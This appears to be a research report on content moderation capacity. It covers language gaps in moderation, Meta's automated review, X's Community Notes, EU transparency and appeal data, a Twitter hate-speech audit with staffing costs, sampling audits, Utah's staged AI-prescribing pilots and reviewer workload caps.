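Reviewers who know the language, or have a perfect translation, may still leave harmful posts up if the rules don't account for the abuse in them. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to apply rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Harmful posts stayed up because their insults had no Spanish equivalent, and the moderators had little power to change the rules. Tamil users said that platforms left caste-based harassment up because American-style rules didn't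 list caste.

In the same study, 58% of the Tamil speakers surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 42% of Quechua speakers, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic speakers and 22% of Kiswahili speakers. These answers come from frequent users and don't show how many of the removals were mistakes. The Kiswahili respondents often said they had broken the rules.

### Whether the gap between languages is closing

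AI models have become good at general comprehension of languages other than English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages and found them remarkably accurate, though worse than people in every language, by varying amounts. The models did better in several Romance languages than in English, despite having less training data for them. So a language with less data than English doesn't necessarily get worse results, at least if it is closely related to others with plenty.

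Moderation is harder than comprehension because it requires judging insults, irony and local politics. The meme study found no simple advantage for English in moderation either. In one set-up, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.57 on English memes, 0.73 on Italian ones and 0.37 on German ones, where 1 is perfect. In another, its German score rose to 0.73. Prompting can evidently matter as much as language, so a single score for each language is not very informative. All six languages in the study (Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish) have many speakers, so it did not test models on less widely spoken languages.

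Tests by native speakers in smaller languages are less encouraging. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes AfriHate, a 2025 collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages, labelled by people who know the local culture. Models did much better in some of these languages than in others. Most safety tests contain no mixed-language text. The difficulty extends beyond small languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that full automation would remove too much or miss too much in every language it studied.

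The gap has therefore probably narrowed for languages with a lot of text, but there is too little evidence to say whether it has narrowed for others. Published tests also use older models. The meme study used Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its scores may understate what a platform could achieve now.

Meta is expanding its use of AI in content review without waiting for better tests. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI over the next few years to find and remove severe violations, such as scams and illegal content. Hutchinson (2026) reports that by June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff with AI. Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reports that in August, India's government asked Meta to keep people involved, warning that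 removals based on keywords ignore context.

Meta employees told *The Guardian* in November that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

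Both accounts could be accurate, because an average across languages mostly reflects the widely used ones. Suppose 95% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in widely used languages and 5% in small ones. If AI made 15% fewer mistakes in the widely used languages and 25% more in the small ones, the total would still fall by 13%.

The number of languages a system covers is no better a guide. Nicholas and Bhatia note that Meta said in 2021 that its XLM-R model could detect harmful content in over 100 languages. A model can score a post in any of them and still be wrong. To settle the dispute with its employees, Meta would have to publish error rates by language and say who judged the answers.

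### Volunteers and Community Notes

Users already speak every language on a platform, and some will check posts without pay. The largest scheme of this kind is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic model that X uses to predict each rating:

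rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general level of all ratings.
- iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be.
- iₙ is how helpful the note is, whatever the rater's viewpoint.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, roughly from left to right.

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings and iₙ stays low. X publishes notes with a high iₙ if they pass some further checks. This makes it harder for one political side to take over the system, but a note needs enough raters from both sides, and a small language may not have them.

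Participation is very uneven across languages. In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) counted 671,358 notes written in 79 languages between September 2024 and June 2025. English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and French made up over 90% of them. Volunteers wrote fewer than 700 notes in Indian languages, including 391 in Hindi and 96 in Tamil, although India is among the countries that post the most on X. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none that raters found helpful enough to publish.

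Size doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Raters approved 24% of Serbian notes, the highest rate among the 15 languages with more than 1,000 notes, compared with 8% of English ones. German had almost five times as many notes as Italian, although the programme reached Germany and Italy in the same month and users in the two countries post about equally often. X opened the programme in India only in April 2024, so participation there may have grown since. The software that identified the languages was least reliable for the rarest ones.

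Andreou and Sirivianos used data up to June 2026 to find out why notes in some languages are rarely published. They recalculated each language's publication rate as if its notes had received the same distribution of ratings as notes overall.

| Language | Notes with enough ratings to analyse | Share published | Share after adjusting for number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,334,630 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
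| Greek | 1,921 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Korean | 916 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

The typical Greek note received 19 ratings, about half the overall figure of 37. After the adjustment, the Greek shortfall disappears, which suggests that Greek notes lack raters and that the publication rule doesn't treat them unfairly. Hindi remains below average for reasons that are unclear from the data. The adjustment may overcorrect, because people see published notes more often and so rate them more. The analysis also leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings, which are probably most common in the smallest languages.

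Someone reading a false claim in Greek doesn't see the correction, whether the rule or a lack of raters kept it from appearing. X has versions of its model for smaller communities, but none of the 149 published Greek notes came through the one meant for particular language groups.

Even with plenty of volunteers, Community Notes would replace only part of a reviewer's work, because notes add context to misleading posts, but threats and slurs have to be removed. Lien and Vishwanath propose that Facebook ask randomly chosen users who speak the language whether a flagged post breaks the rules. This would have caught the "Monkey" error, and it would cost far less than hiring staff.

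The risk is that the majority then judges speech about a minority. In Myanmar in 2017, most of the Burmese speakers Facebook could have asked about anti-Rohingya posts would have belonged to the Buddhist majority. Volunteers can also organise. Elswah and colleagues found large groups of Arabic and Kiswahili speakers reporting accounts to get them removed, sometimes because the platform had ignored real abuse and sometimes to silence people.

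### Why missing reviewers also mean missing labels

A platform with few fluent reviewers, like Facebook in Myanmar, also has few labelled decisions to train a model to replace them. Those labels may also be unreliable. One industry employee told Shahid and colleagues that a company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they didn't understand.

Bad labels also make the model's errors harder to detect. Suppose reviewers work from translations and mark the "Monkey" post as harmless. A model trained on these labels learns to leave such posts up. If the company then tests the model against other decisions by the same reviewers, it counts the model's mistake as a correct answer, so accuracy on its test can rise while threats stay online.

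Recent models can often apply a written rule straight away, so they need fewer labelled examples, and a shortage of training labels matters less than it did. But measuring how often a model is wrong still requires someone who knows the right answers. A second model used to check the first may well repeat its mistakes if both have the same gaps in their Tamil.

Public test sets offer limited coverage of many languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 collections of tests covering 219 languages. Of these languages, 36% appeared in only one collection. Across the collections, 56% of the individual language versions were translations, mostly from English. A test translated from English can measure whether a model recognises an English insult in Tamil, but it won't include a caste slur that has no English equivalent. Even collections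 built for hate speech can be small. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes one capped at 1,000 test examples per language.

Nicholas and Bhatia call this a free-rider problem. Once someone publishes a good dataset, every company can use it, so each has a reason to let another pay for it. Small firms told Shahid and colleagues that big technology companies wanted their tools and data only for free. A Quechua linguist who contacted Google said the company proposed unpaid work. Quechua researchers rely on volunteers, and labelling a dataset takes months.

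Outside researchers also need posts to label, and Meta, X and Reddit have restricted access to theirs. The researcher who followed Kenyan election slang couldn't get recent or old posts. Many people who could produce good labels therefore can't get the posts they need, and the companies that hold those posts have too few people who can read them.

A company could still measure some of its errors without keeping permanent reviewers for every language. If a fluent reader checks 400 randomly chosen removals in one language, the share they find to be wrong will usually be within five percentage points of the true share. At 30 seconds per removal, the check takes less than three and a half hours. The company could pay for this in every language it serves, although a language with several dialects would need several readers.

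Finding out what the model misses takes much longer. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a reader has to read about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations, which takes more than 800 hours. Concentrating on posts the model scores as suspicious would be faster but would leave out the insults the model doesn't recognise.

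## How much review large platforms do, and how much would be enough

The best public information on how much human review takes place is in the reports the EU requires every six months from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. Estimating how much would be enough is harder, but researchers have tried to do so for hate speech on Twitter.

### Removals and moderators

Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by software without human review. That leaves about 6.1 million removals for the company's 3,738 moderators, or about 1,640 each, which is 13 a day over 125 working days.

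The figure greatly understates their work because it counts only reviews that ended in a removal, so a moderator who reviews 50 videos and removes one is counted as having done one review. The moderators Elswah and colleagues interviewed had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. At that pace, 1,640 reviews would take about two days.

It also leaves out appeals, which platforms are not allowed to decide by software alone. EU users filed 15.4 million complaints about TikTok's decisions in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that compiles the platforms' reports. That is about 4,200 complaints per TikTok moderator at the time, and more than twice the number of removals that involved a person.

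All three companies in the table have reported large drops in staff. X's figures cover moderators worldwide, and the latest one in the table is two years old.

| | Monthly EU users | Earlier number of moderators | Latest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 189 million | 6,354 (first half of 2024) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) |
| Meta | 264 million on Facebook, 297 million on Instagram | About 7,700 (March 2026 report) | About 5,900 (first half of 2026) |
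| X | About 65 million | 2,294 (autumn 2023) | 1,275 (April–September 2024) |

TikTok's number of moderators has roughly levelled off, rising by 64 from the previous six months. A high share of automated removals doesn't show that software has made the missing moderators unnecessary, because the share also rises when moderators remove fewer posts. Suppose software removes 94 harmful posts and moderators remove six. If the company dismisses half the moderators and the rest find only three, the automated share rises from 94% to 97%, although the software is no better and three more harmful posts stay up.

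Large platforms cannot have people review everything. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of items of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. If each moderator reviewed 800 items a day, reviewing 200 billion items in three months would take about four million moderators. A company therefore has to decide how many of the most suspicious or most widely seen posts it should pay people to check.

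### What appeals show about errors

Users in the EU have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That rate differs greatly between platforms. The table combines Maynard's complaint figures for the second half of 2025 with the number of actions that platforms reported taking on their own initiative, such as removing or restricting a post.

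| | Actions | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". But it covers only contested decisions, and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to contest them. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, or only 2.75% of its actions.

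The true error rate could still be well above 2.75%, because many people with a good case never complain. If every reversal was correct and concerned one of these actions, then

error rate = reversals as a share of all actions / share of wrongly treated users who complain

TikTok's error rate would be 5.5% if half of the wrongly treated users complained, and 27.5% if only a tenth did. TikTok would have to review a random sample of uncontested decisions to find out which figure is closer.

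TikTok publishes a more direct estimate, quoted by Social Media Today, that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the same period were "confirmed as correct". Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) reports that software handled 93.8% of about 112 million removals, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.5 million mistakes. TikTok reversed almost three times as many decisions on appeal, but that figure probably covers more than removals, since people can also complain about suspended accounts, lesser restrictions, and posts that they reported and TikTok left up. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 4.8% of them, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

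YouTube's low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. Its original decisions may be better, its appeal reviewers may be stricter, or its users may file more hopeless complaints. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users in those six months for complaints it considered "manifestly unfounded", which could also discourage people with good cases. How easy it is to complain also affects the numbers. The EU has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

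People who lose a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body. Very few do, but platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes these bodies decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard wonders whether only strong cases get that far or platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. The records of one body suggest a third explanation.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that the centre made more than 10,000 decisions but saw the disputed content in only about 3,000 cases. In the rest, the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. Adding the roughly 7,000 default wins raises the platforms' losses to about 88%, close to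 the rate Maynard found across all dispute bodies. Most of these losses were therefore defaults, which don't show whether the platform's original decision was wrong.

The cases the centre examined are more informative, though people chose which ones to bring. The centre found that 52% of contested removals were wrong, and that platforms should have removed 70% of the reported hate speech they had left up. The hate speech figure ranged from 58% on YouTube to 83% on TikTok. Campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the hate speech disputes and presumably picked clear violations. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and it knows of only a handful of those cases in which the platform complied.

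### Faults in the published figures

Besides publishing these totals, platforms send the reason for each decision to the EU's public database. Since February 2026 the reports have followed a standard template, so outsiders can use a computer to compare the reports with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for eight platforms, using 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025.

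The totals for actions that platforms took on their own initiative should match, but often they don't:

| | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records of automation are also unreliable. X reported making almost all the decisions in its database entries without automation, and nearly all of them on the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labeled no database entries as fully automated. X's report also listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

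The template includes a question about how accurate platforms' automated systems are, but accuracy is nearly useless for judging how much a platform misses. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but a recall of 0.15%, meaning its systems caught about one violation in 700. Both figures can be true if about 1% of the content broke the rules, because a system that flags almost nothing is then right about the harmless 99% while missing nearly every violation. YouTube may have calculated recall unusually, since it reported 99.96% for ads. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, and a recall of 52%.

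Platforms also have to break these measures down by language, which would help show where reviewers are most needed. Only Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead.

These faults make comparisons between platforms risky. A small counting error can't explain the large fall in TikTok's staff, but a change in whom TikTok counts could explain part of it. The figure of 1,640 removals per moderator indicates only the rough scale at best.

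### Hate speech that stayed on Twitter

Even perfect reports of this kind would not show how much harmful content platforms leave up. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 audit led by Manuel Tonneau, measures how much hate speech Twitter left up in text posts before it became X.

The researchers sampled 540,000 tweets from eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. The samples came from the 375 million tweets and retweets, posted on one day in September 2022, that Tonneau and colleagues had used to compare the number of moderators with the number of posts. Three native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's policy, which defined hate speech as an attack on a group such as a religion or nationality. Their agreement was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On average across the languages, about 0.29% of tweets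 were hateful, or some 225,000 new hateful tweets a day.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users had deleted some of the other 20% themselves, so Twitter removed less than 20%. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the people who posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of the others. After adjusting for other characteristics of the tweet and its author, the researchers found no clear sign that hateful tweets were more likely to disappear. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

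Violent hate speech did not disappear more often than other hate speech either. However, the main sample contained only 60 violent tweets, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The sample also excludes tweets that Twitter removed within about ten minutes, before they could be collected. The researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases such as "kill all jews" and got 90 matches. Five were real calls for violence, so Twitter had evidently not caught all the obvious cases immediately. A list of banned phrases would be a poor substitute for review, since the other 85 matches would have been false alarms.

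Elon Musk took over about a month after the tweets appeared. Most enforcement probably happens in the first few weeks after a tweet is posted, so the researchers attribute most of the failure to the previous management.

### Poor judges that rank well

The audit tested popular open-source classifiers, a commercial tool called Perspective API, and the language model GPT-5.1, and found that software alone would remove too much or miss too much. GPT-5.1 could find most of the hate speech only by also flagging many harmless tweets. The other classifiers' most common false alarms were tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group.

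The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. These averages imply that a reviewer who reads only that top group finds a hateful tweet about once in every 22, compared with once in 345 when reading at random. Twenty-one harmless tweets for each hateful one would be far too many if software removed the whole group, but a person can dismiss a harmless tweet in seconds.

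The researchers used this ranking to simulate a review team:

1. The best classifier for the language gives every tweet a score between 0 and 1 for hatefulness.
2. The system multiplies this score by log(1 + e), where e is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the tweet's first ten minutes. Hateful tweets that are spreading move up the list, and the logarithm prevents a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else.
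3. Moderators work down the list for eight hours a day at 100 tweets an hour, or 36 seconds each. Three of them review every tweet independently, because people often disagree about what is hateful. Each moderator therefore adds 100 × 8 / 3, or about 267 tweets, to the team's daily total.
4. When the team's time runs out, every hateful tweet it has reviewed counts as removed. The result is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to those tweets, which stands in for the exposure that review would have prevented.

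The simulation takes its staffing figures from the report that X filed in autumn 2023. X then had 81 German-speaking moderators, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). Hate speech accounted for 31% of X's manual decisions in 2024, so the researchers assign the same share of moderators to it. For German, that is 25 people, who can review about 6,700 tweets a day, or roughly half a percent of all new German tweets.

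With the staff X reported, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across six languages. X gave no numbers for Indonesian and Turkish. Review would have prevented almost no exposure in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, so the average for English, French and German must have been nearly 50%.

### The cost of preventing 80%

The audit then estimates the cost of preventing 80% of exposure. It assumes a wage of $20 an hour for English and adjusts it to local prices for other languages, giving about $15 for German and $4.50 for Arabic. The table compares the cost with the largest fine a regulator could impose. The numbers of moderators for English and German follow from the costs and wages. The percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

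| Content | Moderators needed | Yearly cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | About 1,100 | 1.3% of revenue | 10% of revenue (UK) |
| German | About 470 | $21 million | €50 million, about $52.5 million (German law in 2022) |
| All eight languages | 21,665 | 7.9% of revenue | 10% (UK) or 6% (EU) |

By the same method, X had about 700 moderators working on English hate speech and would need roughly 60% more. For German, it would need 19 times as many as it had.

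The result depends heavily on how many moderators review each tweet and how long they take. If one moderator reviews each tweet instead of three, the total for all languages falls to 7,222 moderators and 2.6% of revenue. If that moderator also takes 18 seconds instead of 36, it falls to 3,611 moderators and 1.3%. Neither calculation allows for the extra mistakes that fewer or faster reviews would cause, because the simulated moderators never make mistakes.

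The amount of review needed also depends on whether the goal is to prevent most exposure to hate speech or to find most of it. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, while 11% received 80% of the engagement, so a team can prevent most exposure without finding most of the hate speech. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets in the eight languages would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as meeting the exposure target. But preventing most exposure may do little for someone who receives a threat in a reply that nobody else reads.

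### Whether the limit is money or technology

The researchers conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms use their resources, not because of technical limits. Twitter's record partly supports this. The company acted against scams and adult content far more than against hate speech, so it could enforce a rule when it chose to. Even the staff that X reported after large job cuts could have prevented about a quarter of the exposure to hate speech by working down a ranked list.

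But the cost depends on how well the classifier ranks tweets, because better ranking leaves fewer harmless ones for people to read. English and German together need only about 1,600 of the 21,665 moderators, which leaves some 20,000 for the other six languages. Arabic needs at least ten times as many moderators as German to reach a similar level, partly because people post far more in Arabic and partly because the classifiers rank Arabic tweets less well. For Turkish, the best classifier scored 0.02 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.31 for French. A better Turkish classifier would save a great deal of money, so the shortage of reviewers in these languages is partly a technical problem.

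Some of the simulation's assumptions also make review look more effective than it would be. The system ranks each tweet by its first ten minutes of engagement, then counts that same engagement as prevented, although it happens before anyone can review the tweet. This estimate works only if later engagement follows the same pattern. Tweets that become popular after an hour would rank too low, and the calculation would not count the harm they do. The simulated team also ranks a whole day's tweets at once and has no queue, whereas a real team would need spare capacity to keep waits short. Training, management and office costs would add to the wage bill.

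Other assumptions may make the cost estimates too high. Three reviewers per tweet is more than platforms normally use, and a platform has information that the public classifiers lacked, such as an account's history. For English, costs could rise severalfold and still stay below the maximum fine. But the total for all eight languages already exceeds the EU's maximum fine, and its difference from the UK's is not statistically significant.

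X's revenue has also fallen. Social Media Today reports that X made $710 million from advertising in the first half of 2026 and that subscriptions were bringing in about $1 billion a year. If X earns roughly $2.4 billion a year, the same review for all eight languages would cost about 17% of its revenue instead of 7.9%, and English alone would cost 2.7%. X probably has fewer posts to review now, which would lower these figures.

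Comparing costs with maximum fines is also a poor guide to what a company will do, because the company has to consider how likely a fine is. Preventing 80% of exposure in German costs 40% of the maximum German fine. A company that cared only about fines would therefore save money by doing nothing unless it saw at least a 40% chance each year of paying the full amount. Germany fined Facebook €2 million and Telegram about €5 million under that law, both for failures of procedure or reporting. In the audit, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear in German than in languages without such a law. The EU's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching transparency rules. The researchers accept that penalties work only if regulators enforce them.

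The audit covers only five of the EU's 24 official languages, including English, Spanish and Portuguese. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock for each of the other 19 would take about 95 people. At the German wage, that would cost about $3 million a year, or 0.06% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. X could clearly afford that. But how much hate speech those reviewers would find depends on how well software can rank posts in languages such as Maltese and Estonian, which nobody tested.

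## Ways to get more oversight from the same number of reviewers

An organisation that can't hire more reviewers can use the ones it has differently. Reviewers can check a random sample of decisions, or work to a time limit that leaves them enough attention for each case. Better tools can shorten each review, and an AI model can screen the cases first. These measures help little if reviewers have stopped examining the cases, which the organisation can test by slipping known mistakes into the queue.

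### Checking a random sample

In a sampling audit, reviewers check a random part of the decisions after the fact to estimate the error rate of all of them. Suppose they check 300 decisions and find no error. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If reviewers check a random sample of 300 decisions and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At 30 seconds per decision, the audit takes two and a half hours, whether the system made 10,000 decisions or ten million.

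A sample of n decisions with no errors rules out error rates above roughly 3/n. Ruling out error rates above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes an error-free sample of about 3,000 decisions, ten times as many as for 1 in 100.

| Error rate to rule out | Decisions to check, if none is wrong | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25 hours |
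| 1% in each of 25 languages | 7,500 | 62.5 hours |

Languages need separate samples because a small one barely appears in a joint sample. If 1% of a platform's decisions concern Estonian posts, a sample of 300 contains about three of them. Every Estonian decision could be wrong while the overall error rate was 1%. Checking 25 languages separately would take the 17 reviewers from the earlier example less than a day, if they could read all 25. But with that many tests, it is more likely that at least one language with too many errors will pass by chance. To be 95% confident about all 25 at once, the organisation would need about 620 error-free decisions in each language, or 15,500 in total.

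Even if a system is wrong only 0.5% of the time, a sample of 300 decisions has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. An audit that finds one error in 300 decisions rules out only error rates above about 1.6%, so it's wise to plan for a larger sample. If auditors also overlook 40% of wrong decisions, finding no errors in 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

The main objection to sampling is that it helps keep the overall error rate down but does little for the individuals the system has wronged. A platform that makes 10,000 decisions a day with a 1% error rate wrongs 100 people a day, and a daily sample of 300 decisions finds about three of them. The other 97 have to appeal. An audit can still help them if the organisation traces an error to its cause and reopens similar decisions. But if nobody can undo the harm, finding the cause helps only people affected by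 later decisions.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a way to move towards sampling gradually. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system picks from a list of preapproved treatments. It prescribes only creams and other topical products and does not cover severe acne. The pilot has three stages:

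1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For the next 500 patients or so, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews all of them afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks only a sample.

Published accounts differ on the number of doctors and the sampling. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor in the first stage and weekly sampling in the last. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying two doctors independently approve each early prescription, and the final sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. To advance a stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with the doctors and cause no serious adverse events, and the state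 must approve in writing.

These stages can reveal a system that often chooses badly, but they include too few patients to detect rare harm. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above 3%. With 500 patients, it excludes rates above 0.6%. A serious reaction to an acne cream is presumably much rarer than either. Meeting the agreement target on so few cases is also weak evidence, because a system that matches the doctors in 95 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

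Utah has set a stricter test for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. This makes sense because a wrong decision about an antidepressant can do more harm than one about a face cream. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling begins only after Legionَ's AI meets both thresholds.

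Agreement also depends on which doctor does the checking. A third Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews nearly 200 common medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. ICT Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* adds that agreement rose to 97% after a second doctor's review. The system would therefore meet a 95% target only after the second review. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

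Some harms don't show up when a doctor checks prescriptions one at a time. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could match the existing prescription and pass an audit. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

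The acne pilot partly addresses this with weekly check-ins, after which patients who aren't improving go to a clinician. Once sampling begins, a doctor may never look at nine out of ten routine prescriptions, but patients can message a doctor at any time. The director of the state's AI office told KSL that board members also helped develop the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim legal liability for harm from the system's outputs. Acne is a favourable case for sampling because patients can usually see that a treatment has failed, whereas someone wrongly refused by a credit model has no such evidence.

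### Limiting total review time

Some limits apply to contributors, like DataFusion's cap of three open pull requests per person. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito adds a cap on total reviewer time, for example 100 hours a week. Reviewers take submissions in order, and a submission counts as finished only when they have reviewed it to the required depth. When the hours run out, the remaining submissions wait until the following week. If a submission is harder than expected, reviewers finish fewer that week instead of hurrying.

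The institution sets the daily workload cap from its own records. For each type of task, it plots daily workload against errors, such as missed defects, wrong approvals and decisions that were later reversed, and sets the cap somewhat below the point where errors start to rise. Suppose a platform's reviewers get 3% of decisions wrong on days when they handle up to 600 posts each, 4% at 700 and 7% at 800. At 30 seconds per post, 600 posts take five hours, so the cap for 17 reviewers would be at most 85 hours a day, enough for 10,200 posts. If 12,500 posts arrive each day, the backlog grows by at least 2,300 a day.

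The records contain only the errors that somebody found. If tired reviewers approve bad decisions and nobody complains, a busy day looks as accurate as a quiet one. Busy days may also bring different cases. Naito therefore recommends regular tests with planted errors, which don't depend on complaints.

The cap limits how much reviewers work, but the backlog still grows without limit if work arrives faster than the cap allows, so the institution then has to limit what it admits. The proposal is for institutions where anyone can submit, such as patent offices and journals. It estimates the burden of each submission from features a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the usual figure for the field, then multiplies the ratios above 1 together, with adjustable weights. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims,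 pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Anyone who exceeds a score threshold or a personal allowance has to give up some of their own time to make the extra submission. In Naito's example, they wait in an office that checks their identity. The wait is two hours, or as much as 16 if the score is eight times the threshold. A fee would be simpler, but one high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people. Naito uses the waiting room to show that an institution could restrict submissions without judging their content or using reviewers' time, but doesn't recommend it as it stands because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away.

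Even on Naito's assumptions, the full design typically postponed overload by only three years compared with adding reviewers alone, across 100,000 simulated scenarios. In most scenarios, the advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, which seems likely now that an AI model can shorten a document on request. Limits on the number of submissions per person held up better, but they are hard to introduce by law. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

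A cap harms the people who have to wait. Naito replies that even without a cap, an overloaded institution rations its attention by reviewing everything badly, and that people can at least see and contest an open queue. This argument is persuasive for patents, where applicants keep their filing date while they wait. It is much less persuasive for a threat that stays online or a tenant whose lease is about to end. Naito would give urgent types of case a priority lane, but if most of the work is urgent, as in content moderation, that lane has the same problem as the original queue.

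### Tools that shorten each review

A tool can save reviewers time by pointing them to the part of an item that matters. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, measured this with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts: a third without help, a third with the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of the attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

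| | Effect on time per post | Moderators who became faster | Moderators who became slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule shown | None | 20% | 28% |
| Words highlighted and labelled | 1.34 seconds less | 36% | 12% |

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and the highlighted words saved 7.4% of that time. Accuracy did not change significantly. The moderators mostly ignored the rules, which they already knew, or looked at them only when in doubt.

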